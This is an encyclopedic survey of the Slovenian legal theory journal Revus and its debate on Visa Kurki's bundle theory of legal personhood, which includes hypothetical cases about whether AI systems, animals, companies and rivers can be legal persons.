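# Revus, the Slovenian legal theory journal, on personhood for artificial agents

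## The journal and the theory of legal personhood it debated

Revus is a peer-reviewed Slovenian journal of constitutional theory and philosophy of law, free to read online. Its first issue, published in January 2003, opened with a founding editorial by Ciril Ribičič and Andraž Teršek (2003), *Uvodnik ob ustanovitvi Revusa*. The journal's subtitle was then "European constitutionality review", which the Slovenian library catalogue COBIB.SI still lists. In issue 20, *Volitve in demokracija* (2013), the editors replaced it with the current subtitle, which they thought better described what they had been publishing.

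The publisher, Klub Revus, is a non-profit society in Kranj. Neither readers nor authors pay, according to *About the Journal*. The journal publishes mainly in English and Spanish, but the editors also take papers in French, Italian, German and several South Slavic languages. The editors post articles on OpenEdition as they finish them, so an issue stays open for some time. Issue 56 (2025), for example, opened in December 2025 and closed the following March.

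Revus often prints criticism of an author followed by the author's reply. For instance, eight critics wrote in the journal about a book by the legal philosopher Kenneth Himma, and *Kenneth E. Himma’s reply to critics* (2023) announced his response there.

The journal's main contribution on artificial agents is a symposium of this kind from 2021. Artificial agents are human-made systems, either software or robots, that act with some independence from their makers and users. The symposium discussed *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) by Visa Kurki, a legal theorist at the University of Helsinki. AI is a secondary topic in both the book and the symposium. Most of the papers treat it as one case alongside animals, corporations, foetuses and rivers, and what they say about it depends on a general theory of what a person is in law.

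### Legal persons and legal rights

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as a person. Western legal systems largely agree on who qualifies. In the later book *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) names two central categories: natural persons, who are born human beings, and artificial persons, such as companies and states. A company is therefore a legal person, although nobody supposes it has a mind.

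Legal personhood matters because a legal person can typically own property and be a party to contracts and court cases, and nobody can own a natural person. Many people in history lacked all or part of this status, and slaves are the standard example. Under the English common-law doctrine of coverture, a married woman's legal status largely merged into her husband's. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights accordingly includes a right to recognition everywhere as a person before the law.

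Kurki separates four questions that people debating the subject tend to conflate: what it means to be a legal person, which entities are legal persons, which could be, and which should be. In the 2019 book, Kurki mostly answers the first and third, so a reader can accept the whole theory and still oppose personhood for animals.

The usual definitions of a legal person mention rights and duties, but "right" is ambiguous. Kurki relies on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who broke the concept down into simpler legal relations, now known as Hohfeldian positions, in two articles from 1913 and 1917. Five of these positions matter here, and a debt illustrates most of them. Suppose Maria owes Ali money.

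- A duty is something the law requires of its bearer. Maria has a duty to pay.
- A claim-right is the other side of someone else's duty. Ali has a claim-right that Maria pay.
- A liberty is a permission, with no duty on anyone else to make room for it. Jane may look at her neighbour's garden from her window, but the neighbour may put up a tall fence.
- A power is the ability to change legal relations. Ali can waive the debt, and Maria's duty is then gone.
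- An immunity is protection against somebody else's power. Ali's brother cannot waive the debt, so Ali has an immunity against him.

Lawyers disagree about when one person's duty gives another a claim-right. On the interest theory, a person holds a claim-right when someone else's duty typically serves their interests. On the will theory, a person holds one when they control the other's duty and can demand performance or waive it. Ali has a right on either account. A dog is a harder case because it has an interest in not suffering but cannot demand or waive anything.

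### The Orthodox View and the beliefs it has to fit

Kurki's target is what he calls the Orthodox View, on which being a legal person is the same as holding, or being able to hold, legal rights or duties. The 2019 book distinguishes five formulations. Zsófia Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, sets them out as follows:

1. A legal person holds at least one right and bears at least one duty.
2. A legal person holds at least one right or bears at least one duty.
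3. A legal person has the capacity for rights and duties, whether or not it has any at present.
4. A legal person has the capacity to take part in legal relations with other persons.
5. A legal person simply is a set of legal norms, spoken of as if it were someone.

The fifth formulation comes from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that the person is the set of rights and duties that the law attributes to a human being. He considered the human being, as flesh and blood, a matter for biology. The other four formulations instead describe an actual or potential bearer of rights or duties.

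Jurists often trace the Orthodox View, and the idea that everything is either a person or a thing, to the Roman jurist Gaius, but Kurki doubts this in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* (2017). Gaius divided an introductory textbook into persons, things and actions, but slaves appear under both persons and things, which would be strange if the headings excluded each other. Much later scholars seem to have introduced the sharp division to put Roman law in order. Hugues Doneau gave "person" a technical sense in the sixteenth century, and the German jurist Hermann Vultejus seems to have been the first to claim that slaves were not persons. Even Leibniz, who built a system of private law on persons as subjects and things as objects of rights, let a horse inherit a bridle. If this history is right, the Orthodox View does not have two thousand years of legal practice behind it, though that alone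 does not make it false.

To test it, Kurki uses what he calls extensional beliefs: widely shared beliefs about who is and who is not a legal person. Raffael Fasel, in *Shaving Ockham*, one of the symposium papers, picks out five:

1. Human beings who are born, sentient and alive are legal persons.
2. Nonhuman animals and human foetuses are not.
3. Slaves were not.
4. The legal personhood of adults of sound mind differs in relevant ways from that of infants and people with severe mental disabilities.
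5. Some artificial entities, such as corporations, are legal persons.

According to the abstract of the 2019 book's *Introduction*, the test is based on a version of reflective equilibrium, in which a theorist adjusts general principles and particular convictions to each other until they fit. Such convictions are evidence for or against a definition. They can be revised, but a definition that contradicts several of them is hard to defend.

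### Why holding rights does not make a person

Kurki's best-known argument starts from animal welfare law. Most jurisdictions forbid people to inflict unnecessary suffering on many kinds of animal. This duty typically serves the animals' interests, so under the interest theory they hold a claim-right not to suffer in that way. Under the second formulation of the Orthodox View, one right is enough to make something a legal person, so these animals are already legal persons. Hardly any lawyer believes that they are, and Kurki concludes that holding a right cannot be what makes something a legal person.

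An earlier chapter by Kurki, *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, makes the same point with foetuses. Under the interest theory, a foetus holds rights wherever the law forbids certain forms of abortion, but most jurists would say personhood begins at birth.

Defenders of the Orthodox View can reply in several ways, and the strength of the argument depends on Kurki's answers. One reply is to adopt the will theory of rights, under which animals hold no rights and so, as expected, are not legal persons. But a newborn child can no more demand or waive a duty than a dog can, so this reply also excludes newborns, who are clearly legal persons. Slaves are a problem for it too, because in the American South before the Civil War they could appeal against criminal convictions, which Kurki counts as a right even under the will theory.

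Another way to exclude animals from legal personhood is to require that legal persons bear duties as well as hold rights. In 2014, a New York court refused to grant a chimpanzee the rights of a legal person on the grounds that chimpanzees cannot bear legal responsibilities. Infants cannot bear them either, so this requirement also excludes small children.

The third formulation, the capacity for rights, is harder to refute. It dominates in continental Europe, where some civil codes contain it, and it treats personhood as a status that the law must confer before an entity can have any rights. Kurki replies that the idea works in private law, where people acquire rights by dealing with one another, but does little elsewhere. Once a legislature has made it a crime to kill or beat somebody, that individual has the corresponding rights (on the interest theory), and declaring that they "can hold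 rights" in criminal law would add nothing. Kurki also imagines a woman, Solveig, who may own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has the capacity for rights in the private-law sense, but it would be very odd to call her a legal person.

Kurki has found a conflict among the Orthodox View, modern theories of rights and the extensional beliefs, but the conflict alone does not show which of them to give up. Someone could keep the Orthodox View and deny that welfare statutes give animals any rights, and Fasel notes that the finding that they do "is not beyond controversy". The argument for giving up the Orthodox View is that the same conflict arises with foetuses, slaves and infants, and no single change to the theory of rights resolves every case. This is a good argument against equating personhood with holding at least one right. It leaves open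 what else personhood requires, and Fasel thinks a much simpler answer than Kurki's will do.

### The Bundle Theory

Kurki's Bundle Theory models legal personhood on ownership. Many lawyers explain ownership as a bundle of entitlements, such as those to use a thing, exclude others from it and sell it. An owner can lack one of these entitlements and still be the owner. Kurki likewise describes legal personhood as a cluster of separate but connected legal positions. He calls groups of these positions incidents of personhood and sorts them into passive and active incidents.

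| Group | Incident | What it means for the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, substantive | Fundamental protections | The law protects the holder's life, liberty and bodily integrity |
| Passive, substantive | Special rights | Others can owe the holder duties under a particular arrangement, such as a contract |
| Passive, substantive | Capacity to own property | Things can belong to the holder |
| Passive, substantive | Insusceptibility to being owned | The holder cannot be anyone's property |
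| Passive, remedial | Standing | Someone can bring a case in the holder's name |
| Passive, remedial | Victim status | Criminal law can recognise the holder as the victim of a crime |
| Passive, remedial | Capacity to undergo legal harm | An injury to the holder can give rise to compensation |
| Active | Legal competences | The holder can make contracts and manage the other incidents without a representative |
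| Active | Onerous legal personhood | The holder answers for its own conduct, for instance in criminal law or in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs |

Passive legal personhood consists of the incidents that protect or benefit an entity and require no action from it. Kurki's example is an infant, Mari. She cannot sign anything, but she can own property, a guardian can enter a contract in her name, and a representative can sue on her behalf if somebody injures her. An animal under ordinary welfare law has almost none of these incidents. It has an owner, cannot be a party to a contract, and usually has no standing in court. Its protection is also weaker in kind. Folková describes the fundamental protections as rights that nobody may weigh against other interests, whereas a ban on *unnecessary* suffering permits whatever suffering the law regards as necessary. So the theory can grant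 that animals hold claim-rights and still explain that they are not legal persons because they have too few of the incidents.

Active legal personhood consists of the incidents that an entity has through acting in law. An adult of sound mind, such as Solveig in ordinary circumstances, decides which contracts to make and is responsible for any breach. This requires some agency, because nobody can make contracts without some understanding of what they are. The distinction between passive and active personhood also accounts for the fourth extensional belief, since infants and adults are both legal persons but differ in their legal situation.

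Personhood comes in degrees on this account because an entity can have some of the incidents without the others. An adult of sound mind has them all, while an infant has only the passive ones. The law of the antebellum South treated slaves as property for most purposes but could still punish them for crimes, so Kurki can describe them as having the burdensome active incident and very little else. Under the Orthodox View, they must be either persons or nonpersons. The slow progress of married women towards full legal status is similarly hard to fit into that view, because no single date marks the change. An entity can even be neither a person nor a thing, like the medieval outlaw, who lost the protection of the law without becoming anybody's property.

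Kurki's theory leaves the boundary of legal personhood blurred. As Folková observes, he gives no minimum number of incidents and names none as indispensable. He holds that the incidents belong together because they function together in society, which explains why lawyers have a single concept for them but does not decide borderline cases. Kurki concedes that the Orthodox View is easier to explain and draws clearer lines. In the 2023 book he offers a partial compromise, calling anything that holds a right or duty a "legal subject" and keeping "legal person" for the richer status. Under these definitions, animals with welfare rights are already legal subjects.

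Kurki uses "legal platform" for a set of legal positions held together as a unit, as distinct from the entity that holds them. Someone who sets up a one-person company has two platforms, a natural one and the company's, and can lose money on the second without affecting the first. Kurki thinks Kelsen's definition fits the platform, not the person. In his view, a legal person must exist outside the law and be able to hold claim-rights or perform acts. Rivers and idols therefore cannot be legal persons, whatever a legislature declares, but some artificial agents might be, as he argues in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), the sixth chapter of the book.

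### The 2021 symposium

Issue 44 of Revus carries six contributions on the book and a rejoinder by Kurki. The contributions are by Brunello Stancioli, Fasel, Ngaire Naffine, Raimo Siltala (*Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*), Maija Aalto-Heinilä with Juha Karhu, and Paweł Banaś (*Why cannot anything be a legal person?*). Kurki has since further developed Naffine's distinction between "legalist" and "realist" accounts of the person. The journal's list of English-language papers also includes a later article, in issue 51 (2023), on legal personhood as a cluster property.

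## Whether an artificial agent can be a legal person

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki aims to clarify what making artificial agents legal persons would involve, without arguing for or against it. The chapter deals with "strong AI", meaning systems that can act like a human being in the relevant respects, which Kurki assumes will exist sooner or later. The incidents of personhood such a system could hold depend on the reason for granting them. Kurki considers three contexts: the value of the AI itself, its responsibility for harm, and its role in commerce.

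Whether the AI has conscious experience matters mainly in the first. An AI can make a contract without understanding contracts as a human does, as long as its business partners can rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it has signed. They can then treat it as if it had beliefs and aims, an attitude philosophers call the intentional stance. Kurki allows that a moral contract might require real mental states, but he thinks a legal one does not.

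### An AI that matters for its own sake

In Kurki's terminology, something has ultimate value if it matters for its own sake. People can owe duties to such a being, whereas they can only have duties concerning an ordinary object. An AI with ultimate value could therefore hold claim-rights and be a purely passive legal person, like an infant or somebody in a coma. It would not need to understand contracts or manage property, since a human representative could act for it. The fundamental protections would be the most important incident of legal personhood for such an AI, though Kurki thinks many or all of the others could be relevant too.

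Kurki leaves open what would give an AI this value, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI could have it. Sentience is the obvious candidate. He says many of the chapter's questions would need to be reconsidered if AIs became sentient.

Even a sentient AI with rights would not automatically be a legal person. Kurki imagines a society that comes to believe its humanoid household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act banning gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots do have ultimate value, the Act gives them claim-rights, but Kurki classes them with animals as right-holders that are not legal persons. They would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

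### Responsibility for harm

In 1981, an industrial robot at a Japanese motorcycle factory killed a maintenance worker by pushing him against nearby machinery. He had entered a restricted zone without properly shutting the robot down. The robot had no features that would make punishing it sensible.

Kurki's contrasting example is an AI that owns property, trades shares and can weigh legal consequences. It calculates that insider trading will be profitable, even allowing for the risk of getting caught, and starts to collect inside information. When the authorities find out, the AI has to pay large fines and compensate the people who lost money, while its designers pay nothing.

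Such an AI would have onerous legal personhood, meaning that it could be held legally responsible for its own conduct. It would need enough agency to take legal consequences into account, but not sentience. To pay fines or damages, it would also need the capacity to own property. An AI without property could be disabled as punishment. The threat could work even on a system with no wish to survive, because a disabled AI cannot achieve its goals.

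Kurki doubts that programming AIs never to break the law would make all this unnecessary. A programmer could refuse and build an AI that treats a fine as one more cost. Some breaches of the law are also useful. In his example, a hotel breaks its contract with a family of four by moving them to a room across the road, at a discount, so that a party of twelve can book the whole building, and everyone is better off. Finally, an AI might get the law wrong, and in that case perhaps it should at least pay for the harm.

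A more serious objection is that an AI does what people program it to do, so its programmers or owners should answer for it. Kurki replies that programmers often cannot predict what a system that learns for itself will do. He also thinks that punishment can deter an AI whether or not the AI is morally responsible in a full sense. Even if the AI is liable, the law can still punish someone who deliberately builds a criminal AI. He compares AI liability to the criminal liability of slaves in the antebellum South, which protected both slave owners and third parties from slaves' crimes.

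This is a reasonable case that punishing an AI could make sense, provided the AI changes its behaviour when the law threatens a sanction. Compensation is a separate problem, because an AI can pay damages only out of what it owns. If its designers are not liable, as in the insider-trading example, its victims may recover very little. Kurki mentions one possible remedy, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's suggestion that an AI could buy insurance.

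### Share-trading software and who pays for its losses

Investment banks already use software that buys and sells shares too fast for people to approve each trade. Legal writers often classify such software in one of three ways: as a tool, as a representative of the bank, or as a legal person. Kurki finds this too crude and adds two scales. Separateness is how distinct the assets and debts under the AI's control are from its owner's. Independency is how far the AI can make legally binding decisions without anyone supervising or cancelling them. Someone can have a high degree of one but not the other. For example, where minors can own property, a father's creditors cannot normally take his teenage daughter's savings, but he still has some control over how she spends them.

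Suppose the software makes a disastrous trade. Who pays depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who holds the assets | Whom the trade binds | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is the bank's tool | The bank | The bank, in every case | The bank, which may be able to sue the designer |
| The AI is the bank's representative | The bank, though the AI might own something too | The bank, if the AI kept within its authority | The bank for authorised trades; for others, the trading partner, unless the AI can pay |
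| The AI runs a subsidiary that the bank owns | The subsidiary | The subsidiary | The subsidiary, then its creditors; the bank loses only what it invested |
| The AI runs a company that nobody owns | The company | The company | The company, then its creditors |

Kurki places today's trading software in the first row. It trades in the bank's name and with the bank's money, so it is not a legal person. A bank might prefer the second arrangement if it worried that an AI would wrongly infer from earlier contracts that the bank would accept a new one. The new contract probably stands if the AI is a tool, but it may not if the AI is a representative that has exceeded its authority.

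The third arrangement looks more like personhood. The AI could decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, and its duties would be distinct from the bank's. The Orthodox View would therefore count it as a legal person, but Kurki does not. He compares the subsidiary to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could use to do business, with the master's liability limited to the fund's value. The master could end this arrangement at will, and the slave remained property. The bank can likewise take back the subsidiary whenever it wants, so Kurki regards it as an extension of the bank's personhood rather than a new person. He takes the same view of one-person companies in general.

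The fourth arrangement comes from the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that US law allows the owners of a limited liability company to abolish its board and have the company do whatever an algorithm determines. A uniform statute lets such a company exist without members for up to ninety days, a limit Bayern thinks founders can waive. A sole founder could then withdraw and leave the AI in charge of a company that has no owners. Kurki does not vouch for this reading of company law, but he agrees that if it is correct, the AI would be a legal person.

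This raises a difficulty for Kurki, who holds that an entity normally needs ultimate value to have claim-rights. He answers that an AI without ultimate value can hold claim-rights as the administrator of a project that humans have set up. He imagines a property tycoon who wants to raise the value of his land in a district where nobody will deal with him. The tycoon founds AI Inc. to promote business there, funds it and gives up all control. Elisabeth then signs a contract to pay AI Inc. $5,000. She owes the money to AI Inc., not to the tycoon, who gains from it only as any other local landowner would. The AI holds the claim-right only while it runs the company.

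Kurki then supposes that a programming error leads the AI to use the company in ways that harm its founder and everyone else. The AI's claim-rights no longer serve any human project. But as long as the legal system recognises the company's contracts, he would still call the AI a legal person, because contracts would make little sense if contractual duties were owed to nobody. He adds that a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a moral error.

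### Why not just anything can be a legal person

Many writers think that a legislature can make anything a legal person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, for example, say that AI can certainly be a legal person, because all it takes is a decision by a legislature, a court or a head of state. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View. In *Can nature hold rights?* (2022), he calls one of the main reasons for holding it the "deference argument": legal authorities determine which entities can be legal persons, so more or less anything can be one.

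As a counterexample to the view that anything can be a legal person, Kurki's 2023 book gives a sip of coffee that he took on 26 June 2022 at 5.35pm. It is hard to see what a statute conferring legal personhood on that sip would mean, which suggests that there are some limits. In setting them, Kurki largely follows the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, who required that a legal person be able to have interests and suffer harm. Active legal personhood also requires the capacity for rational action. Kurki concludes that the possible legal persons are mainly sentient beings and groups that act together, with AI systems as a possible third case.

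Kurki's distinction between a legal person and a legal platform helps him defend this limit. He accepts that a legislature passes a valid law when it declares an idol a person, and that courts and banks can work with the set of legal positions the law creates. In his view, however, the legislature has created a platform, and who holds it is a separate question. The idol has no interests and does nothing, so the holder must be the human who administers the platform on its behalf. AI Inc. is different because no human administrator remains and the AI makes the decisions.

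The distinction allows Kurki to deny that an idol is a person without denying that the law about it is in force. It does not prove that there are limits, because someone who thinks an idol can hold claim-rights will say that the idol holds the platform.

### The dispute over limits in Revus

Banaś objects that this makes legal personhood depend on the wrong kind of fact. His Revus paper relies on the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi's classification of social kinds, which he also explains in *Ontology of Legal Personhood* (2025). For some kinds, a community creates the category and sets the conditions for membership, and whether something meets them is then an objective matter. For others, the community must also recognize each member individually. Legalists, who think the law can give personhood to anything, put legal persons in the second group. Banaś classes Kurki as a realist, someone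 who thinks an entity must have certain features before the law can make it a person.

Banaś argues that, on Kurki's theory, both legal persons and legal platforms rest on non-social features. One way to reach this conclusion about platforms is to note that a platform needs a suitable holder. Legal positivists should find this reliance on non-social features suspicious, because they believe that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature has enacted. Banaś proposes that the limits on personhood are pragmatic. The 2025 article describes a view of this kind, on which a community grants the status for some purpose, such as helping the economy or protecting the entity, and nothing in the entity's nature rules it out. On this view, no discovery about an AI system's inner life could show that it cannot be a legal person. The decision would depend on whether the status served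 a useful purpose.

In the 2023 book, Kurki calls the positivist argument confused. He replies that legislatures can enact whatever the constitution allows, but legal scholars still have to explain what the enactments amount to. Some scholars, for example, accept company law in full and argue that companies are really just groups of human beings. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a legislature's declaration settles the matter, but it is less effective against Banaś, who can agree that scholars must explain the law and still hold that the best explanation is pragmatic. Kurki's own treatment of the malfunctioning AI Inc. seems to support Banaś. Kurki counts the AI as a person because the institution of contract would otherwise stop making sense, which is a pragmatic reason. Kurki and Banaś are therefore closer on AI than they are on rivers.

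Siltala defends conventionalism, on which legal personhood is a matter of legal convention, and complains that Kurki never explains in his book what we need the concept for. Kurki's 2023 book partly answers this. He thinks that legal personhood is usually a conclusion lawyers draw once they know an entity's rights and duties, not a reason for giving it any. The exceptions include categories such as "natural person" and "limited liability company", which stand for a known set of rights and duties. If he is right, a judge would learn very little from a statute that merely called AI systems "persons", but a new category with a defined set of rights and duties could be useful. Kurki also distinguishes reasons for granting personhood that concern the entity's own entitlements from those that concern the effects on others. Companies are legal persons because of the effects on others, and trading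 software could be granted personhood for the same kind of reason.

Siltala also sees no objection in principle to a legal spokesman for a sacred river or rock, who would express its supposed will much as priests do for an idol. If the same applied to AI, a system would need only a guardian to be a legal person, not feelings or competence. Kurki replies that Siltala's argument is implausible. Priests who believe that a rock has a soul have good reason to treat it as a person, and a lawyer describing their duties may have to speak as if it had one. But someone analysing the arrangement from outside can still say that the rock has no soul and is not a legal person. By the same reasoning, users' mistaken belief that a chatbot has feelings would not make it a passive legal person.

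Legal systems that already count non-sentient beings as persons are a harder test. Stancioli (2021), in *A bundle of rights and Pachamama*, compares Kurki's theory with the law of two such systems, Bolivia and Ecuador. If one starts from the concept of Pachamama, or Mother Earth, then rivers, trees and lakes become persons too. Stancioli presents this as a theoretical "counter-offer" to Kurki, meant to rescue non-Western ways of life and give people strong means of protecting nature.

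Kurki's discussion of a similar case in the 2023 book suggests how he might respond. A New Zealand statute describes the Whanganui River as an indivisible, living whole with physical and metaphysical elements. Kurki says that anyone who accepts this description will probably find it reasonable to regard the river as a legal person, since it would have interests and perhaps agency. On a secular Western view, the conclusion is less obvious. This is fair, but it means that his limit depends partly on a worldview that many people in these countries do not share. Stancioli's examples still give little help to advocates of AI personhood. They show that a legal system need not require sentience for personhood, but the case for recognising Pachamama rests on a way of life and on the protection of nature, and neither is a reason to recognise software.

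Four years before the symposium, Pietrzykowski (2017) argued in *Towards modest naturalization of personhood in law* that science should have some influence on who counts as a person. Law has long rested on what he calls juridical humanism, the view that human interests are the only ultimate good the law serves. He thinks natural science increasingly undermines the beliefs behind this view. His "modest" naturalisation would revise the law's assumptions in the light of science while leaving room for ethical and practical concerns. If this approach were applied to AI, evidence about whether a system can feel would be relevant to its legal status but not decisive. Pietrzykowski has also proposed a category of "non-personal subjects of law", which inspired Kurki's distinction between legal subjects and legal persons. The robots protected by the imaginary Robot Welfare Act would be non-personal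 subjects.

### The legal position in 2025 and 2026

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they cause. AI and robotics experts objected in an open letter the following year, and EU law instead treats AI systems as products and places the obligations on the companies that make, supply and use them. In Ohio, House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed to deny AI systems legal personhood. If Bayern is right about company law, a ban would also have to cover companies that an AI controls, because such an AI could gain most of the commercial incidents without being declared a person. Scholars remain divided. Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and Giovanni Sartor have surveyed the options for giving AI systems a legal status, while the computer scientist Joanna Bryson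 opposes legal personhood for them. Kurki cites her early paper "Robots Should Be Slaves" as an example of the view that AIs can never matter morally. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), Bryson argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, so making any artefact a legal person would damage justice and democracy. This is a strong objection to giving AI systems the fundamental protections, but a weaker one to giving them a limited commercial status, since companies are not our peers either and have long been legal persons.

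## Objections to personhood as a bundle of legal positions

Banaś and Siltala dispute which entities can be legal persons. Other critics in Revus object to Kurki's underlying claim that personhood is a cluster of legal positions, none of which is essential. Some think a simpler definition fits the same evidence, and others question the evidence.

### Fundamental rights as a simpler test

Fasel reviews the book from the standpoint of animal rights law and says almost nothing about AI. He starts with two American lawyers, Steven Wise and Gary Francione, whom Kurki treats as defenders of the Orthodox View. Wise led the Nonhuman Rights Project's court petitions for chimpanzees. On Kurki's reading, both believe that animals have no legal rights because they are property, and so overlook the claim-rights that welfare laws already give animals.

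Fasel argues that neither Wise nor Francione believed this. In 1998, Wise wrote that criminal statutes in some jurisdictions had "already created legal claim-rights" for animals. He wanted animals to have stronger "dignity rights", such as bodily integrity and liberty. Francione also accepted that animals have many rights on Hohfeld's analysis, but he thought only rights that stop people from sacrificing the holder's interests for others' benefit were worthy of the name. If Fasel is right, both lawyers link personhood to a special class of rights, and Kurki's argument from welfare law does not affect their views.

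Kurki has some evidence for his reading, since Wise also held that Hohfeldian positions exist only between legal persons, which would leave animals with no claim-rights at all. Fasel concedes that Wise is ambiguous. But the definition that Fasel takes from the two lawyers can be defended without relying on them.

According to his Fundamental Rights View, legal persons are those who hold fundamental legal rights. Such a right is a complex set of protections for its holder's basic interests. Competing interests cannot easily override it, and the holder or a representative can enforce it in court. Fundamental rights resemble human rights, except that nonhumans can hold them too.

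Fasel then checks the view against the five extensional beliefs. Born human beings hold human rights, so they are persons. Animals and foetuses generally hold weaker rights at most, and slaves lacked human rights, so none of them qualify. Infants can differ from adults because the view does not require everyone to hold the same fundamental rights. Corporations qualify because many jurisdictions give them some fundamental rights, such as the right to property.

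The view handles human beings, animals and slaves well. Foetuses are mostly unproblematic too, though Fasel notes that the constitutions of Slovakia and Chile extend some fundamental rights to them. His answer on infants is weaker. Adults differ from infants largely because they make their own contracts and are responsible for their own conduct. Fasel's view allows for this difference but does not explain it, because he expressly leaves duties aside.

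Corporations are a harder case still. In the 2023 book, Kurki generalises broadly that European corporations are not subjects of fundamental rights law. This seems too strong, since the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". But that wording creates another problem for Fasel. A company has this right because it is already a legal person, so the right cannot make it one.

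Kurki conceded in 2019 that a thicker conception of rights fits the extensional beliefs much better than the ordinary one. He returned to the subject in *On Legal Personhood*, his rejoinder to the symposium. According to Bloomsbury's online notes on animal rights, *On Legal Personhood* discusses how far thin and thick rights matter in Francione's and Wise's theories. The 2023 book treats Fasel's proposal as a new formulation of the Orthodox View that keeps its simplicity, which seems right. The proposal avoids the argument from animal welfare law, but the Bundle Theory still explains more about companies and adults who act for themselves.

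### One concept or several

Fasel also doubts that there is a single bundle. He suggests that legal personhood may be what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept, whose instances have overlapping features but no one feature common to all. Personhood in habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, may resemble personhood in contract law without belonging to the same whole. Kurki agrees that no single incident is indispensable, so they disagree about whether the incidents form a unity. Kurki says they do because they function together in Western legal systems. Fasel replies that Kurki's book leaves the function of legal personhood unsettled.

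Courts sometimes speak as if there were several kinds of person. Fasel cites an Oregon appeal court that in 2013 treated a horse as a "person" under a rule allowing police to enter property in an emergency. Kurki discusses Tommy, the chimpanzee in the 2014 New York case. He says that if the court had granted habeas corpus, one could have called Tommy a "subject of habeas corpus", but Tommy would not have become a legal person without qualification. Fasel answers that courts and campaigners already speak of "persons for the purposes of habeas corpus" without difficulty.

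Fasel's main example is a citizens' initiative launched in 2016 in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt to give nonhuman primates a constitutional right to life and to bodily and mental integrity. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, the cantonal government objected that the federal Civil Code conclusively denies animals the status of legal persons with rights. The cantonal parliament declared the initiative invalid in 2018, but the canton's constitutional court overruled it in 2019. Blattner and Fasel (2021), in *The Swiss Primate Case*, quote the court as holding that cantons may "expand the circle of rights holders beyond the anthropological barrier". Both helped draft the initiative and advised its supporters, so Fasel had a stake in the case.

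Six people appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which rejected their complaint on 16 September 2020. The court gave its reasons in a press release, *Baselstädtische Initiative "Grundrechte für Primaten" ist gültig* (2020). Cantons may go beyond the protection in the federal constitution, and the initiative would create special rights for primates while keeping animal rights distinct from human rights. It would directly bind only cantonal and communal bodies, which apparently kept no primates, and not Basel's zoo, which is a private company.

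Fasel also reports that the Civil Code's definition of legal persons does not apply throughout Swiss law, and that public law has a different notion compatible with rights for primates. The animal-law foundation TIR (2022) explained that the initiative would give primates enforceable rights against the state. They would still be unable to take part in private legal transactions or, as TIR noted, claim an inheritance or damages from a private individual. Voters rejected the initiative in February 2022.

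The ruling is good evidence that a private-law definition of the person need not control public law, but it is weaker evidence against Kurki. The court only had to decide whether the initiative could be read as compatible with higher law, since Swiss courts give voters the benefit of the doubt. Kurki could also say that the primates would have become subjects of cantonal fundamental rights law without becoming legal persons in general.

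In the 2023 book, Kurki develops the idea of being a subject of one field of law. An infant, for example, is only a passive subject of contract law, while an adult is also an active one. In Finnish criminal law, Kurki finds six statuses, including being protected by the law, being liable under it and being able to consent to what would otherwise be a crime. A person can have one of these statuses without having another. For example, a Finnish court can convict a defendant who was of sound mind during the crime but no longer is at the trial.

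Kurki now says that legal personhood can be seen as having a specific subject status in various areas of law. This is close to Fasel's pluralism, and the two now disagree mostly about whether the various statuses should share a name. Fasel's complaint about terminology is fair, because civil-law systems generally use "legal subject" and "legal person" as synonyms.

### Hermansson's fixed core

Hermansson (2023), in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood*, objects from the opposite direction. He wants a single concept, but one with a fixed core. He distinguishes three ways to structure a concept:

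- A definitional concept has necessary and sufficient conditions. The Orthodox View treats "legal person" this way.
- A prototype concept applies to anything with enough of the typical features, none of which is necessary. "Employee" in Swedish private law is an example. Courts weigh several factors, such as whether someone must do the work personally and whether they may do similar work for others.
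- A dual concept has a core of necessary and sufficient conditions, surrounded by typical but optional features.

Hermansson reads the Bundle Theory as a prototype account. He says that Kurki, in the Revus rejoinder, described the cluster structure as the most original part of the theory.

Hermansson accepts part of Kurki's case against the Orthodox View, agreeing that an entity can hold rights without being a person. He thinks the argument works, but that once representatives are allowed to exercise rights for others, it depends on marginal examples, mainly American slaves and pet trusts. He adds that in Sweden a limited company can have certain rights and duties before registration, even though the Companies Act rules this out, and that some Swedish investment funds used to have rights and duties under tax law without being legal persons.

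Hermansson objects to treating personhood as a cluster of incidents, none of which is necessary. If that were right, there should be, or at least could be, legal persons who lack any given incident. He looks for legal persons without standing and finds none, since even infants have it through a representative. Standing is not sufficient for personhood, because nonpersons occasionally have some too, as when American courts consider cases with animal plaintiffs, but it does seem necessary. He reaches the same conclusion about the capacity to own property and to hold special rights, such as those under a contract.

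A defender of the cluster could count anything with a legal position as a sort of person, but that would bring back the Orthodox View. The defender could also say that future legal persons might lack standing. Hermansson replies that a theory should not obscure present law for the sake of hypothetical cases, and that there would be little point in creating a person whose rights nobody could enforce. He also does not think the cluster is more useful in theory, because it has no clear boundary and a lawyer who learned that something was a legal person could not conclude that it can sue.

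Hermansson therefore proposes a dual concept of personhood, with a core and an optional part. The core consists of the legal positions an entity needs to function in property law, broadly understood: acquiring, holding and transferring property, making contracts, being liable for breaches and for damage to other people's property, and going to court over these matters. A representative can exercise these positions, so infants, Hindu idols and ships can all have them. The optional part includes fundamental protections, victim status, criminal responsibility, marriage and parenthood. He expects the details of the core to vary between legal systems and says that further studies may be needed to confirm that it is sufficient.

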